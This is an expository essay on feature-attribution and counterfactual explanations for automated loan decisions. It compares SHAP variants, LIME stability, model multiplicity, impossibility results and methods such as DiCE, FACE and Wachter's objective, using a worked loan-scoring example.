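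The argument assumes that an explanation should describe how the model itself computes its output. If we accept this, the rest follows without any knowledge of how income and neighbourhood are related in the world. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values conditionally, but to make the calculation practical they treated features as independent, which produces interventional values. Janzing and colleagues think this shortcut was right, and they wrote partly to stop other researchers from "improving" it.

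### The objection about impossible applicants

Aas and colleagues had made that improvement. They regard v(S) as the best prediction of the model's output by someone who knows only the features in S. Such a person would use everything those features reveal about the others, so on this view the conditional version is right. They developed better ways to estimate it and warned that assuming independence can produce very wrong explanations, even of a linear model. But by "wrong" they mean far from the conditional values, which Janzing and colleagues do not accept as the target. The simulations by Aas and colleagues therefore show which method best estimates conditional values, but not whether those are the right values to estimate.

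*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) reports a more independent objection from Frye and colleagues, that interventional values require the model's output for impossible cases. In the loan example, half of the records used to calculate v for income alone combine an income of 40 with the richer neighbourhood, and no applicant in the data has that combination. Kumar and colleagues add that a model has learned little about cases unlike its training data, so its outputs there are a poor guide to how it treats real people. A later section describes how a dishonest lender can exploit this reliance on impossible cases.

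The loan formula ignores the neighbourhood, so the impossible records do no harm. Three other formulas show when such records matter. For this comparison, neighbourhood income is rescaled to equal personal income throughout the data, and all four formulas agree on each applicant's score.

| Formula | Income | Utilisation | Neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 + 2 × income − utilisation | −20 | −15 | 0 |
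| 600 + 2 × neighbourhood − utilisation | 0 | −15 | −20 |
| 600 + income + neighbourhood − utilisation | −10 | −15 | −10 |
| 600 + 7 × income − 5 × neighbourhood − utilisation | −70 | −15 | +50 |

These are the interventional values. The conditional values are −10, −15 and −10 for all four formulas, because they depend only on the scores of people in the data. Conditional values therefore cannot show whether a lender uses the neighbourhood, which is a serious weakness in an audit.

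The last formula shows the problem with interventional values. It gives everyone in the data the same score as the first formula, but the interventional values attribute a loss of 70 points to income and a gain of 50 to the neighbourhood. These numbers would still matter if the applicant got a $5,000 raise and stayed in the same neighbourhood. The first formula would then give a score of 635 and another refusal, while the last would give 660 and an approval. A combination that is missing from the data may still occur next year. The objection is stronger for combinations that can't occur at all, as in Kumar and colleagues' example of a feature defined as the product of two others.

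### Choosing by purpose

Chen and colleagues think interventional Shapley values, which are "true to the model", suit a refused borrower, while conditional values, which are "true to the data", suit a scientist using a model to study the world.

They tested the first claim on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site. They trained a model to predict default, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and set up to ten of them to the average, one by one. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This result was almost guaranteed because they used a logistic regression, which is linear on the scale they measured. In a linear model, the interventional value of a feature is its weight times its distance from the average, which is exactly how much the output changes when the feature is set to the average. The test also changed only the model's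 inputs, so it doesn't show that borrowers could have made those changes, or that their other features would have stayed the same if they had.

For the second claim, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and trained a model that tends to pick one gene from each correlated group. Ranking the genes by conditional value recovered more of the 40. Sharing credit among correlated features helps here because the model's choice between them is partly arbitrary and doesn't matter to the scientist.

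Kumar and colleagues are less willing to give each version its own use, because they find serious faults in both. Besides the impossible cases, they object that conditional values depend on which columns the analyst includes. If the analyst leaves out the neighbourhood, the conditional values in the loan example are −20 for income and −15 for utilisation, so income is the main reason again, even though the model has not changed.

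Aas and colleagues partly solve this by reporting related features as a group. Income and neighbourhood together have a conditional value of −20, the same as income alone when the neighbourhood is left out. But the values match exactly only because the formula is a simple sum. With the extra 10-point deduction, the group gets −23.33 instead of −23.75, and utilisation changes from −18.75 to −19.17, although the added column contains no new information.

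### Is crediting the neighbourhood a false accusation?

The lender's formula does not mark down applicants for living in poor areas, although a neighbourhood value of −10 might suggest that it does, which is a sensitive subject because of US law and history. Janzing and colleagues are right on this question, because changing the neighbourhood field has no effect on the score, and an applicant who moved to a richer area without earning more would gain nothing.

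But a lender can disadvantage a neighbourhood without recording it, by using another feature as a proxy. Kumar and colleagues attribute to Adler and colleagues the view that such indirect influence counts as real influence. Chen and colleagues likewise suggest that conditional values could help to detect bias. They trained a model to predict deaths from four features that did not include body mass index, and the conditional values still gave body mass index some importance because it was correlated with the features in the model.

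In the loan example, there is a gap for an auditor to find, since people in the poorer neighbourhood score 40 points less on average. The interventional value of zero does not reveal it. The conditional value of −10 does, but it measures the gap poorly because it is income's 20-point effect shared between two columns. With a third column that tracked income equally well, each column would get only −6.67. Comparing the two neighbourhoods' average scores directly is simpler and gives the full 40 points. Chen and colleagues also mention that simpler methods, such as checking correlations, can identify proxies.

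Neither value can show whether income is a pretext. A lender might use income because it predicts repayment or because it indicates the applicant's neighbourhood, and the data would look the same. A nonzero conditional value is a reason to investigate a possible proxy, but presenting it to the applicant as a factor that counted against them in the model would be a mistake.

Michiels, De Vos and Suykens (2023), in *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value*, propose reporting a feature's direct and indirect influence separately. They compare two imaginary settings in which a model uses only one of two related features. In court, the model uses a person's criminal record but not race, and the explanation should make that clear. In hospital, the model uses heart rate but not obesity, yet the patient should still learn about obesity because losing weight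 could lower their heart rate.

Their method splits each conditional value into a direct part and a part that works through related features. For the loan applicant, the neighbourhood's −10 is entirely indirect, which answers the accusation. Income's −10 is entirely direct, but it is only half of income's interventional value, because in half of the orders the income is already known from the neighbourhood. So even the direct part is not the full effect of income on the score.

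### Causal values and other comparison groups

The hospital example relies on obesity causing a high heart rate, and conditional values can't distinguish causation from correlation. Causal Shapley values, which Michiels and colleagues credit to Heskes and colleagues, fill in missing features according to what would happen if someone changed the known features in the real world. If people with higher incomes move to richer neighbourhoods, changing someone's neighbourhood would not change their income, and the values are −20 for income and 0 for the neighbourhood. If growing up in a neighbourhood determines what people earn, both values are −10.

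Frye and colleagues' asymmetric Shapley values use causal knowledge differently, dropping the symmetry axiom and averaging only over orders in which causes come before their effects. If neighbourhood determines income, neighbourhood gets the whole −20 and income gets nothing, even though income is the feature in the formula. Kumar and colleagues consider this sensitivity to prior knowledge a significant limitation. A lender may also be tempted to choose the causal assumptions that suit it, since few applicants could dispute them.

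A single-baseline Shapley value compares the applicant with one reference applicant, whose values replace any missing features. Compared with someone who has an income of 60 and a utilisation of 25, the applicant's Shapley values are −40 for income and −30 for utilisation. The lender does not have to decide how to average over a population, but must still choose the reference applicant, and that choice matters for credit notices.

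Watson (2022), in *Rational Shapley Values*, argues that the comparison should depend on what the person wants to know. Someone with an average credit score may want to know why it isn't higher, which a comparison with the average can't explain. Others may want a comparison with people of similar age and income. If our applicant asks to be compared with the three kinds of approved applicants, the average score becomes 671.67, and the interventional values become −26.67 for income and −20 for utilisation. The gap between the applicant's score and the average grows from 35 points to nearly 47.

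Watson also argues that none of the interventional, conditional and causal versions of Shapley values is better in general, because each answers a different question. That seems right, but applicants rarely get to choose which question their explanation answers.

### The objection from logic

The disputes so far concern related features. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, argue that Shapley values mislead even without them. They call a set of features sufficient if fixing those features guarantees the output whatever the others are. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set from which nothing can be removed. One of their examples has two features and four equally likely cases:

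| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last case is the one to explain. Feature 1 alone guarantees the output of 1, so feature 2 is irrelevant. But feature 1 has a Shapley value of 0, while feature 2 has a value of 0.25. The average output is 0.75, and revealing feature 1 first raises it to 1 (+0.25). Revealing feature 2 first raises it to 1.25, and revealing feature 1 then lowers it to 1 (−0.25), so feature 1's two contributions cancel out. Interventional and conditional Shapley values are the same here because the features are unrelated, so choosing between them does not help.

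Létoffé and colleagues answer the complaint that such tables are unrealistic by showing the same fault in models whose inputs and outputs vary smoothly. They quote other researchers who defend SHAP by pointing to its success and its more than 34,000 citations, and reply that popularity does not establish rigour. Others have suggested that experts check the results, but Létoffé and colleagues consider this prone to error for complex models.

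A more convincing reply is that relevance and contribution are different things. The Shapley values correctly divide the 0.25 difference between this output and the average among the features, and they were never meant to identify which features guarantee the output. This justifies the arithmetic, but an applicant who sees a zero beside a feature will probably conclude that it didn't matter, which is false in this example.

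Létoffé and colleagues propose "corrected" scores, which replace the expected output with a value v that is 1 if the known features guarantee the decision and 0 otherwise. For the loan refusal, income and utilisation are both needed to guarantee it, so each scores 0.5 and neighbourhood scores 0. But for complex models, their software checks the guarantee only on a sample, which can be the training data. In the lender's data, neighbourhood and utilisation together also guarantee a refusal. The scores then become two thirds for utilisation and one sixth each for income and neighbourhood, so utilisation is again the main reason and neighbourhood again has a nonzero score, although the model doesn't use it.

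Létoffé and colleagues compared the top five features under the corrected scores with those under SHAP, measuring overlap from 0 to 1. The average overlap was 0.37 on the Adult census data and ranged from 0.05 to 0.84 across the ten tabular datasets. They conclude that the two rankings have essentially no correlation, which is too strong for the dataset with an average of 0.84. A low overlap shows that the choice of v matters in practice, but not which ranking misleads people.

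### Verified values and reporting

Part of the worry about SHAP is that its values are often approximated, and this is becoming easier to address. Exact values are already practical for tree models, but most users rely on estimates for neural networks. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for computing guaranteed upper and lower limits on interventional values. The method groups the possible sets of features, calculates the highest and lowest output the network could give for each group, and splits the groups until the limits are close enough or meet.

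On the German Credit data, the method took a median of 20 seconds to find exact values, compared with 9 seconds for going through every set. On the larger Default dataset of credit-card borrowers, going through every set exhausted the computer's memory, but the method finished in a little over two minutes. It failed to produce tight limits on three other datasets with fewer than 60 features. Such a guarantee rules out estimation errors, so a lender could be certain that the interventional value for income was −20, but would still have to decide whether to use the conditional value of −10 instead.

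That choice has to be disclosed. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every attribution method relies on assumptions. They propose a ten-item checklist for studies that report attributions, meant to make researchers state choices such as how they represented missing features and what they compared the case with. A lender could apply the same principle by replacing "Income: −20" with "Income accounts for 20 of the 35 points between your score and our average applicant's, with missing features filled in from all applicants." An auditor could reproduce that figure, and an applicant could at least see that the comparison was with the average rather than with the cut-off.

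## Why the same decision can get different attributions

A lender can keep the same comparison group and treatment of missing features and still get different attributions for the same refusal. The attributions may change because LIME draws randomly altered copies of the record, one figure in the record is slightly different, an analyst switches methods or the lender retrains its model. Correlation between features tends to make the differences larger. Some of this variation is error that more computing can reduce, and the rest occurs because the attributions accurately measure different things.

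### Random copies and the width of the neighbourhood

*When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) calls LIME unstable by design because it draws new copies of the case every time it runs. Its explanation of the loan's numerical score stays the same, because any sufficiently varied set of copies recovers a linear formula exactly. But its weights for the yes/no decision can vary. Suppose the copies follow a bell curve around the applicant, with standard deviations of $10,000 for income and 10 points for utilisation, and all count equally. With a very large number of copies, the weights settle at about +1.9 percentage points of approval per $1,000 of income and −1.0 per point of utilisation, close to the 2-to-1 ratio in the lender's formula. But if LIME drew only four copies, combining incomes of $30,000 or $50,000 with utilisations of 45 or 65, the lender would approve just one of them and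 the weights would be +2.5 and −2.5. Drawing more copies fixes this error. SHAP has the same problem when it samples sets of features, and sampling more sets fixes it.

Changing the width of the neighbourhood also changes the weights. With a standard deviation of 5, they settle at about +0.6 and −0.3, which are also correct but describe a smaller area with fewer approvals. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves a limit on how fast the explanation can change from one case to the next in a simplified version of LIME. The limit is the model's steepest slope divided by twice the width, so halving the width doubles the limit. A wider neighbourhood therefore makes the explanation steadier, but only by averaging over people who are less like the applicant.

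A more stable method is also not necessarily more accurate. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) compared three methods on models whose workings were known, and LIME appeared to be the least stable but the most accurate.

### Small changes to the record

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, argue that similar inputs should get similar explanations. They measure this by searching near a case x for the record x′ whose explanation differs most, relative to its distance from x:

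L(x) = max ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖, for x′ close to x

Here φ is the list of attributions, and a high L means an unstable explanation. LIME and SHAP were stable on a simple linear classifier, but on a neural network their explanations differed considerably between some neighbouring points. For a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees), the search found two nearly identical records with very different explanations. L measures the worst case among nearby points, so it doesn't show what a typical applicant would experience. With LIME, some of the measured change may be sampling noise.

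An explanation can also change sharply because the model's output does. For example, the version of the loan score with an extra 10-point deduction might apply it to incomes up to 40 with utilisation of 55 or more. At a utilisation of 55, the applicant's Shapley values would be −23.75 for income and −18.75 for utilisation. At 54, they would be −21.25 and −10.25. Lowering utilisation by one percentage point almost halves its attribution, and the explanation is right because the score itself jumps by 11 points. In *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, Khan, Hill and colleagues (2022) prove stability guarantees for SHAP and other methods, and these guarantees depend on how smooth the model is.

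Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola ask whether an explanation should be more stable than the model it explains. They think an engineer debugging a model probably needs to see its quirks, while someone trying to understand the underlying phenomenon needs an explanation that leaves them out. An applicant refused because of a quirk is closer to the engineer's position. The lender can check for sampling noise by running the explanation method several times on the same record and measuring how much the attributions vary.

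### The disagreement problem

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and financial firms. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods to explain the same output, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They cared about which features ranked highest, their order and their signs. All but one thought the attribution values were not comparable between methods.

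Krishna and colleagues based six measures of agreement on these concerns, such as the share of top features that two explanations have in common. They then compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four methods based on gradients (the slopes of the model's output) on the COMPAS and German Credit data. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for multiple defendants. The methods disagreed more on German Credit, which has 20 features, compared with seven in COMPAS.

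Sampling noise is unlikely to be the main cause, because they used enough samples for the results to settle. Much of the disagreement may come from methods measuring different things. The loan formula shows how far apart correct answers can be:

| Method | Income | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient: the slope for each feature | +2 | −1 |
| Gradient × input: the slope times the applicant's value | +80 | −55 |
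| Shapley value: points above or below the average | −20 | −15 |

Income has a positive sign in two rows and a negative sign in the third. All three are right, because the positive signs show that a higher income raises the score, and the negative sign shows that this applicant's below-average income lowers it. But on complex models, some of the disagreement may be error. Krishna and colleagues found that disagreement was similar or stronger for neural networks than for logistic regression, and suggest that complex models are harder to approximate.

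In a separate online study, 25 people from universities and companies looked at pairs of conflicting explanations and said which they would rely on. Common reasons were that a method had better theory behind it or was newer (33%), that its explanation matched their intuition (32%), or that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23%). An explanation that matches intuition is plausible but may not be faithful. Of the 14 participants who had encountered disagreements in their own work, seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no clear way to resolve them, and two suggested measuring faithfulness. Krishna and colleagues report the first two groups as 86% of responses, but that is only 12 people.

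*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree more. Practitioners then have fewer conflicting explanations to resolve, but two methods can agree and both be misleading. If the methods measure different things, it's better to decide which quantity the applicant needs than to train for agreement.

### Another model that is just as accurate

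Several models can be about equally accurate but treat individuals differently. This is called model multiplicity, or the Rashomon effect, and *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) points out that it makes the choice of a single model arbitrary. *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions* (Brunet, Anderson and Zemel, 2022) studies how it affects explanations. The paper distinguishes the general effect from underspecification, where the data, model type and settings are all fixed and only the random seed used in training differs.

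One demonstration used 200 neural networks that differed only in their random seeds, and kept the best 3%, with accuracies between 93.3% and 93.6%. For some inputs, these networks gave nearly the same prediction but had gradients in very different directions. So a lender can't assume that models with similar predictions for an applicant will also produce similar explanations.

The four loan formulas in the previous section agree on every applicant's score but not on the interventional value of neighbourhood income, which ranges from −20 to +50. Each value is correct for its own formula, and only the formula in use matters to an applicant who wants to know why this lender refused them. But the main reason on the letter could change after the lender retrains its model, even if the applicant, the score and the decision stay the same.

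Brunet and colleagues work out when such a reversal of sign can happen in a linear model. If the features are independent and centred on zero, the weight of feature k can vary among models whose loss is within ε of the best by a total of

2 × √( ε / (variance of feature k + α) )

where α is the strength of a penalty on large weights. A sign reversal is possible when this range includes zero, which is most likely for a feature that varies little and has a weight near zero. The range grows as two features become more positively correlated, because a model can then raise the weight on one and lower it on the other with little loss of accuracy. Brunet and colleagues also report inconsistent and even contradictory explanations in experiments on three risk-assessment datasets.

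### Correlated features and the Bank of England staff simulation

Correlation also widens the gap between interventional and conditional values. Cickovic and Serafino simulated the effects of correlation in *Explainability in machine learning*, a June 2026 post on the Bank of England's staff blog, which carries staff members' own views. They generated data with 50,000 rows and 50 features, once with independent features and once with correlated ones. The target was a weighted sum of the features plus noise. They trained a linear regression, a random forest, a gradient-boosted model and a neural network, then ranked the features using SHAP, LIME and two methods that measure importance across the whole dataset. They repeated everything 500 times and compared each ranking with the order of the true weights, using a rank correlation in which 1 is a perfect match.

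Agreement was close to 1 when features were independent, but median agreement typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8 when they were correlated, and agreement was negative in some runs. In many runs, one of the three most important features dropped far down the ranking or out of the top ten. The correlations between features were mostly weak, with a median absolute value of about 0.20, which Cickovic and Serafino consider typical of credit-risk data.

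They conclude that the methods do not reliably identify what drives a model's behaviour. However, they compared the rankings with the weights that generated the data, not with what each model had learned. If a random forest relies on one feature instead of a correlated one, an accurate explanation of the forest will differ from the true weights. The linear regression is a fairer test, since with 50,000 rows it should usually learn weights close to the true ones. For the other three models, low agreement could come from the model, the explanation method or both.

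Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, separate these two steps. They examined 150 business papers that used SHAP or LIME and found that 42% drew conclusions about the data rather than the model. In their simulations, individual explanations often disagreed with the true effects even when the features were independent and the true relationship was linear. One reason is that a Shapley value combines a feature's effect with how far the person is from the average on that feature. Their most immediate remedy is to divide the Shapley value by that distance. For the loan applicant, this recovers the weights in the formula, +2 for income (−20 ÷ −10) and −1 for utilisation (−15 ÷ 15).

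The true coefficients are therefore the right standard for studying what causes default, but not for explaining a refusal. If a lender's model relies on the wrong feature, the applicant needs an explanation that shows this.

### What the impossibility theorem rules out

An applicant who sees "income: −20" may want to know whether a raise would help. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a large class of methods, those that are both complete and linear, can't guarantee an answer. A method is complete if its attributions add up as the efficiency axiom requires. It is linear, in the paper's sense, if, when the model is a sum and a feature has its own separate term, that feature gets the attribution it would get from that term alone. SHAP has both properties, as does integrated gradients, which adds up slopes along a path from a reference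 case to the applicant.

Suppose someone sees only the attribution and must guess whether a slightly higher income raises or lowers the score. Specificity (Spec) is their lowest chance of guessing correctly among models where it raises the score, and sensitivity (Sens) is their lowest chance among models where it lowers it. The theorem states that

Spec ≤ 1 − Sens

Guessing by coin flip has a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.5. Always guessing "raises" has a sensitivity of 0 and a specificity of 1. No way of interpreting the attribution can guarantee a better combination of the two than these guesses do.

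The proof constructs models that behave differently near the applicant but have the same attribution. In the loan example, a second lender's score could match the first lender's at incomes of $40,000 and $60,000, but fall by two points for each extra $1,000 between $40,000 and $45,000 and make up the difference before $60,000. Since everyone in the data earns $40,000 or $60,000, both lenders' Shapley values are −20 for income and −15 for utilisation. A $5,000 raise would take the applicant's score to 635 with the first lender and 615 with the second.

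The theorem applies only if the lender's type of model is flexible enough to include such alternatives, as ordinary neural networks are. It doesn't apply if the model is known to be linear, or if the lender has forced the score never to fall as income rises, because that constraint excludes the second model. The theorem as stated doesn't quite cover boosted trees, because they produce steps instead of slopes, though a tree model could imitate the dip. It doesn't cover LIME, because LIME's weights need not add up to the difference from the average. The theorem is about the worst case, so it doesn't show that SHAP misleads most applicants.

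Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also tested neural networks on five tabular datasets, including one about credit approval. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test, while LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better. But when the question was whether to raise or lower a feature, the test counted a higher attribution as a prediction that raising the feature would help. That interpretation is wrong even for the loan formula, where income has an attribution of −20 but raising it helps. The result is a good reason to avoid a common way of using SHAP, but it doesn't show that SHAP values contain no useful information.

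A more direct approach is to enter the new income and look at the score. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that enough queries of this kind can answer such questions reliably. In their example with ten features, about 20,000 queries are enough to detect, with over 90% sensitivity, whether a 5% change in the features can move the output by more than 1%. Checking one proposed raise for one applicant takes a single query.

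### Faithful, stable and complete rankings

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, make a different claim, about retraining. They say that no ranking of collinear features (features that are strongly correlated with each other) can have all three of these properties:

- Faithful: it puts one feature above another whenever the model's attributions do.
- Stable: it is the same for every model that training could have produced.
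- Complete: it puts every pair of features in order, with no ties. This is unrelated to completeness in Bilodeau's theorem.

The four-line proof assumes that equally good models can rank two collinear features in opposite orders. A complete ranking must put one of the two first, and a stable ranking must put the same one first for every model, so it is unfaithful to the models that rank them the other way. In the loan example, one formula uses only income and another uses only neighbourhood income, so no single order is faithful to both.

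The argument is valid, but its conclusion almost restates its assumption, so it matters more how often real models meet that assumption. Caraker and colleagues report unstable attributions in 68% of 77 public datasets. At one point they describe this as the most important feature changing after retraining, which is a stronger claim than a change somewhere in the ranking. Their theorem and survey concern global rankings, which average a feature's importance over many people. The same argument applies to a single applicant if two good models rank that person's features in opposite orders, but the 68% figure does not estimate how many applicants this affects.

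The three describe themselves as independent researchers, and the title page of their May 2026 version names no journal or conference, so there is no sign of peer review. They verified the mathematics with the proof-checking software Lean, which is good evidence that the theorem follows from its assumptions, but this doesn't check the survey. They wrongly say Bilodeau's theorem proves that no method can have both completeness and linearity, although SHAP has both. The survey needs independent replication before anyone relies on the 68% figure.

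### Averaging, grouping and reporting uncertainty

Caraker and colleagues recommend training about 25 models and averaging their SHAP values. In their simulations, this reduced the rate at which pairs of correlated features swapped places from 16–19% to 3–4%. *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling* (2023) also combines models to make explanations more consistent.

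Averaging attributions across models can mislead an applicant, because only one model made the decision. For the four loan formulas, the average interventional values are −25 for income, −15 for utilisation and +5 for neighbourhood income. A lender that used the first formula and reported these averages would be telling the applicant that their neighbourhood helped when it had no effect. The averages would be accurate if the lender also based its decisions on the average of the four scores, because the Shapley values of an average are the average of the Shapley values. Otherwise, averaging is better suited to research on the data than to letters to applicants. Even in research, Ragodos and colleagues found that it only partly corrected the mismatch with the true effects.

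Grouping works better in this example. Income and neighbourhood income together have a value of −20 under all four formulas, so the explanation no longer depends on which formula the lender chose. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) supports grouping in theory. It proves that attributions to single features can fail on very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and gives a positive result for attributions to groups. Cickovic and Serafino also favour groups such as "credit behaviour", but warn that defining them can become a research task in itself when many features are correlated. A group also hides details that some readers need. An auditor can't tell from the −20 whether the lender uses the neighbourhood, and an applicant can't tell which figure to change.

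The third option is to report a range. *But Are You Sure?* (Marx et al., 2022) constructs sets of explanations that contain, with high probability, the explanation of the unknown true model behind the data. This is useful to a scientist, but the applicant is asking about a model the lender already has. For that model, a range is appropriate for sampling error, which the lender can estimate by running LIME or KernelSHAP repeatedly. A range across equally accurate models, such as −20 to +50 for neighbourhood income, belongs in a separate statement about how arbitrary the choice of model was. If the lender merged the two ranges, an applicant might conclude that nobody knew how the model had treated them, even though the lender could calculate it exactly.

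## Counterfactual explanations: what would have reversed the decision

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have got the loan approved, whereas an attribution of −20 for income only compares the refused applicant with the average. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) gave the idea its standard form in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*: the score was p because certain features had certain values, and if they had had these other values, with everything else unchanged, the score would have been p′. They wanted such statements to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time.

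Counterfactual methods run the model on altered versions of a record until the decision changes, so nobody has to describe the inside of the model. The resulting explanation is true of the model as long as someone checks the final output. LIME's weights lack this guarantee because they come from an approximation. Many different counterfactuals can be true of the same refusal, and most of the difficulties come from choosing between them.

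### The objective

Wachter and colleagues search for the altered record x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f is the model's output, y′ is the output the applicant wants and d is the distance from the applicant's record x. The squared term penalises outputs far from y′, and d penalises changes to the record. To find x′, we solve with a small λ, then raise λ and solve again until the output is close enough to y′.

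In the loan example, y′ is 650. With the distance defined below, the best answer at λ = 0.001 is no change. At λ = 0.01 it is an income of $51,250, which scores 647.5, and at λ = 0.1 it is $52,375, which scores 649.75. The score gets closer to 650 as λ increases but stays below it, and the lender would refuse an applicant who scored 649.75, so somebody has to check that the final answer would reverse the decision.

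For the distance, Wachter and colleagues suggest

d(x, x′) = Σ |x(k) − x′(k)| / MAD(k)

where MAD(k), the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of feature k from its own median. Dividing by it puts dollars and percentage points on a common scale, and adding up absolute changes tends to leave most features alone. In the lender's data the MAD is $10,000 for income and 15 points for utilisation, the same as their standard deviations.

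### Three answers for one applicant

The applicant needs 25 more points. Raising income by one unit ($10,000) adds 20 points, and lowering utilisation by one unit (15 percentage points) adds 15. If distance is the sum of the changes in these units, the shortest route changes income alone, because income adds more points per unit. The applicant would need 25 ÷ 20 = 1.25 more units of income, an increase of $12,500 to $52,500.

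Straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of squared changes, counts one large change as farther than two moderate ones. The best answer then changes income by 0.8 units, to $48,000, and utilisation by 0.6 units, to 46, a ratio of 20 to 15. If the applicant's income cannot change, utilisation has to fall by 25 points to 30. All three records score exactly 650.

Wachter and colleagues found the same sensitivity in a neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. They asked what changes would give each student an average predicted grade. For a student with a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3, an unscaled squared distance produced an absurd grade average of 8.4 and an exam score of 20.6. The MAD-weighted sum left the grade average unchanged and raised the exam score to 34.9.

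Once the search allowed only valid race codes, the counterfactuals for both black students in the sample also changed their race to white. This is direct evidence that the network's output depended on race. Wachter and colleagues warn, however, that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant.

### Several answers at once

Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, present DiCE, which looks for k counterfactuals together. It minimises

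(1/k) Σ yloss(f(c(i)), y) + (λ₁/k) Σ dist(c(i), x) − λ₂ × det(K)

The first two terms serve the same purpose as before, but are averaged over the counterfactuals c(1) to c(k). K is a table whose entry for any two counterfactuals is 1 / (1 + the distance between them), and its determinant, det(K), grows as they move apart. For two counterfactuals, det(K) = 1 − 1/(1 + distance)². If distance is the average change per feature, det(K) is 0.83 for the income-only and utilisation-only counterfactuals. Replacing the second with an income of $52,000 and a utilisation of 54, which also scores 650, would reduce det(K) to 0.11.

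DiCE also replaces the squared penalty with one that falls to zero once the output is safely past the threshold, because an applicant needs approval rather than a particular score. Users can set weights and limits for each feature, such as a maximum income. After the search, DiCE tries to return slightly changed features to their original values so that fewer features differ.

Mothilal and colleagues tested the method on neural networks trained on Adult, COMPAS, German Credit and LendingClub data. Nearly all its counterfactuals reversed the model's decision, and on LendingClub they were up to eleven times as diverse as those of the simpler methods. They were also further from the original record than the simpler methods' counterfactuals. Some correctly described the model but were poor advice, such as getting married to earn more.

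### Answers that real people occupy

The nearest counterfactual may describe somebody unlike anyone in the data, or somebody the applicant has no realistic way of becoming. Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues (2019), in *FACE*, respond by accepting only real records as answers and requiring a path to them through other real records. Their method links any two records that are no more than ε apart and gives each link the length

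w(density at the midpoint) × distance between the two records

where w is larger in sparse regions. It removes links that break rules, such as a change of sex, and then finds the shortest path to a record that the model approves with enough confidence and that lies in a dense enough region.

In the loan example, the closest approved applicants are two units away. One has an income of 40 and a utilisation of 25, and the other has an income of 60 and a utilisation of 55. If ε is below two units, FACE returns nothing. Otherwise the two tie, and matching either one would take a larger change than the formula requires.

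Poyiadzi and colleagues tested FACE on artificial data and images of handwritten digits, not on loans. They started with settings so strict that FACE gave no answer, then loosened them until it did. The loosest settings gave bad answers. *Counterfactual Explanations via Locally-guided Sequential Algorithmic Recourse* (2023) points out that a small ε excludes people in sparse regions of the data, including any under-represented group. The FACE implementation used in *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) needs memory that grows with the square of the number of records, so the experiments in that paper used only a sample of the records.

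### Exact answers

Wachter's method and DiCE search for counterfactuals by following the slope of the model's output. Vidal and Ferry (2026) write in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* that such searches can settle on a poor answer, suggest a much larger change than needed, or miss a counterfactual that exists. Decision trees are especially hard to search this way because their stepped output has no useful slope.

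Exact methods express the model as constraints and use a solver to find the best record. OCEAN, by Vidal and Parmentier, does this for collections of trees, using integer programming to minimise the distance from the original record. The new record must follow one path through each tree, its feature values must match every test result on that path, and the wanted outcome must score highest. MACE, by Karimi and colleagues, instead runs a series of yes/no checks. For the loan, it would check whether approval is possible within 2 units (yes), within 1 (no) and within 1.5 (yes), closing in on 1.25.

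Both can include rules about which changes are possible. The guarantee takes extra computing time, since the problem is hard in general, and solvers can fail on large models. It also applies only to the chosen distance. An exact solver would confirm that $52,500 is the smallest sum of changes and that $48,000 with a utilisation of 46 is the nearest in a straight line, but it would give no reason to prefer one over the other.

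*REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) uses constraint reasoning to return conditions as well as single records. The tool works on decision trees and lets users leave some facts unspecified. With the loan formula, the same reasoning would return "any utilisation of 30 or less" for the question "What if my income stays at $40,000?" Leaving both features open would return the whole approval rule. If the tree only approximates a more complex model, the answers are exact for the tree but may be wrong for the model that made the decision.

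### The desiderata and how they conflict

Researchers judge counterfactuals by several properties:

- Validity: the model really gives the other outcome.
- Closeness: the changes are small.
- Sparsity: few features change.
- Plausibility: the changed record resembles those of real people.
- Diversity: a set of counterfactuals offers different routes.
- Actionability: the person could make the changes.
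- Robustness: the outcome stays the same if the record or the model changes slightly.

The table compares the three worked answers with the two nearest approved applicants. Distances are in the units above.

| Income ($1,000s) | Utilisation (%) | Score | Sum of changes | Straight-line distance | Features changed | In the data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
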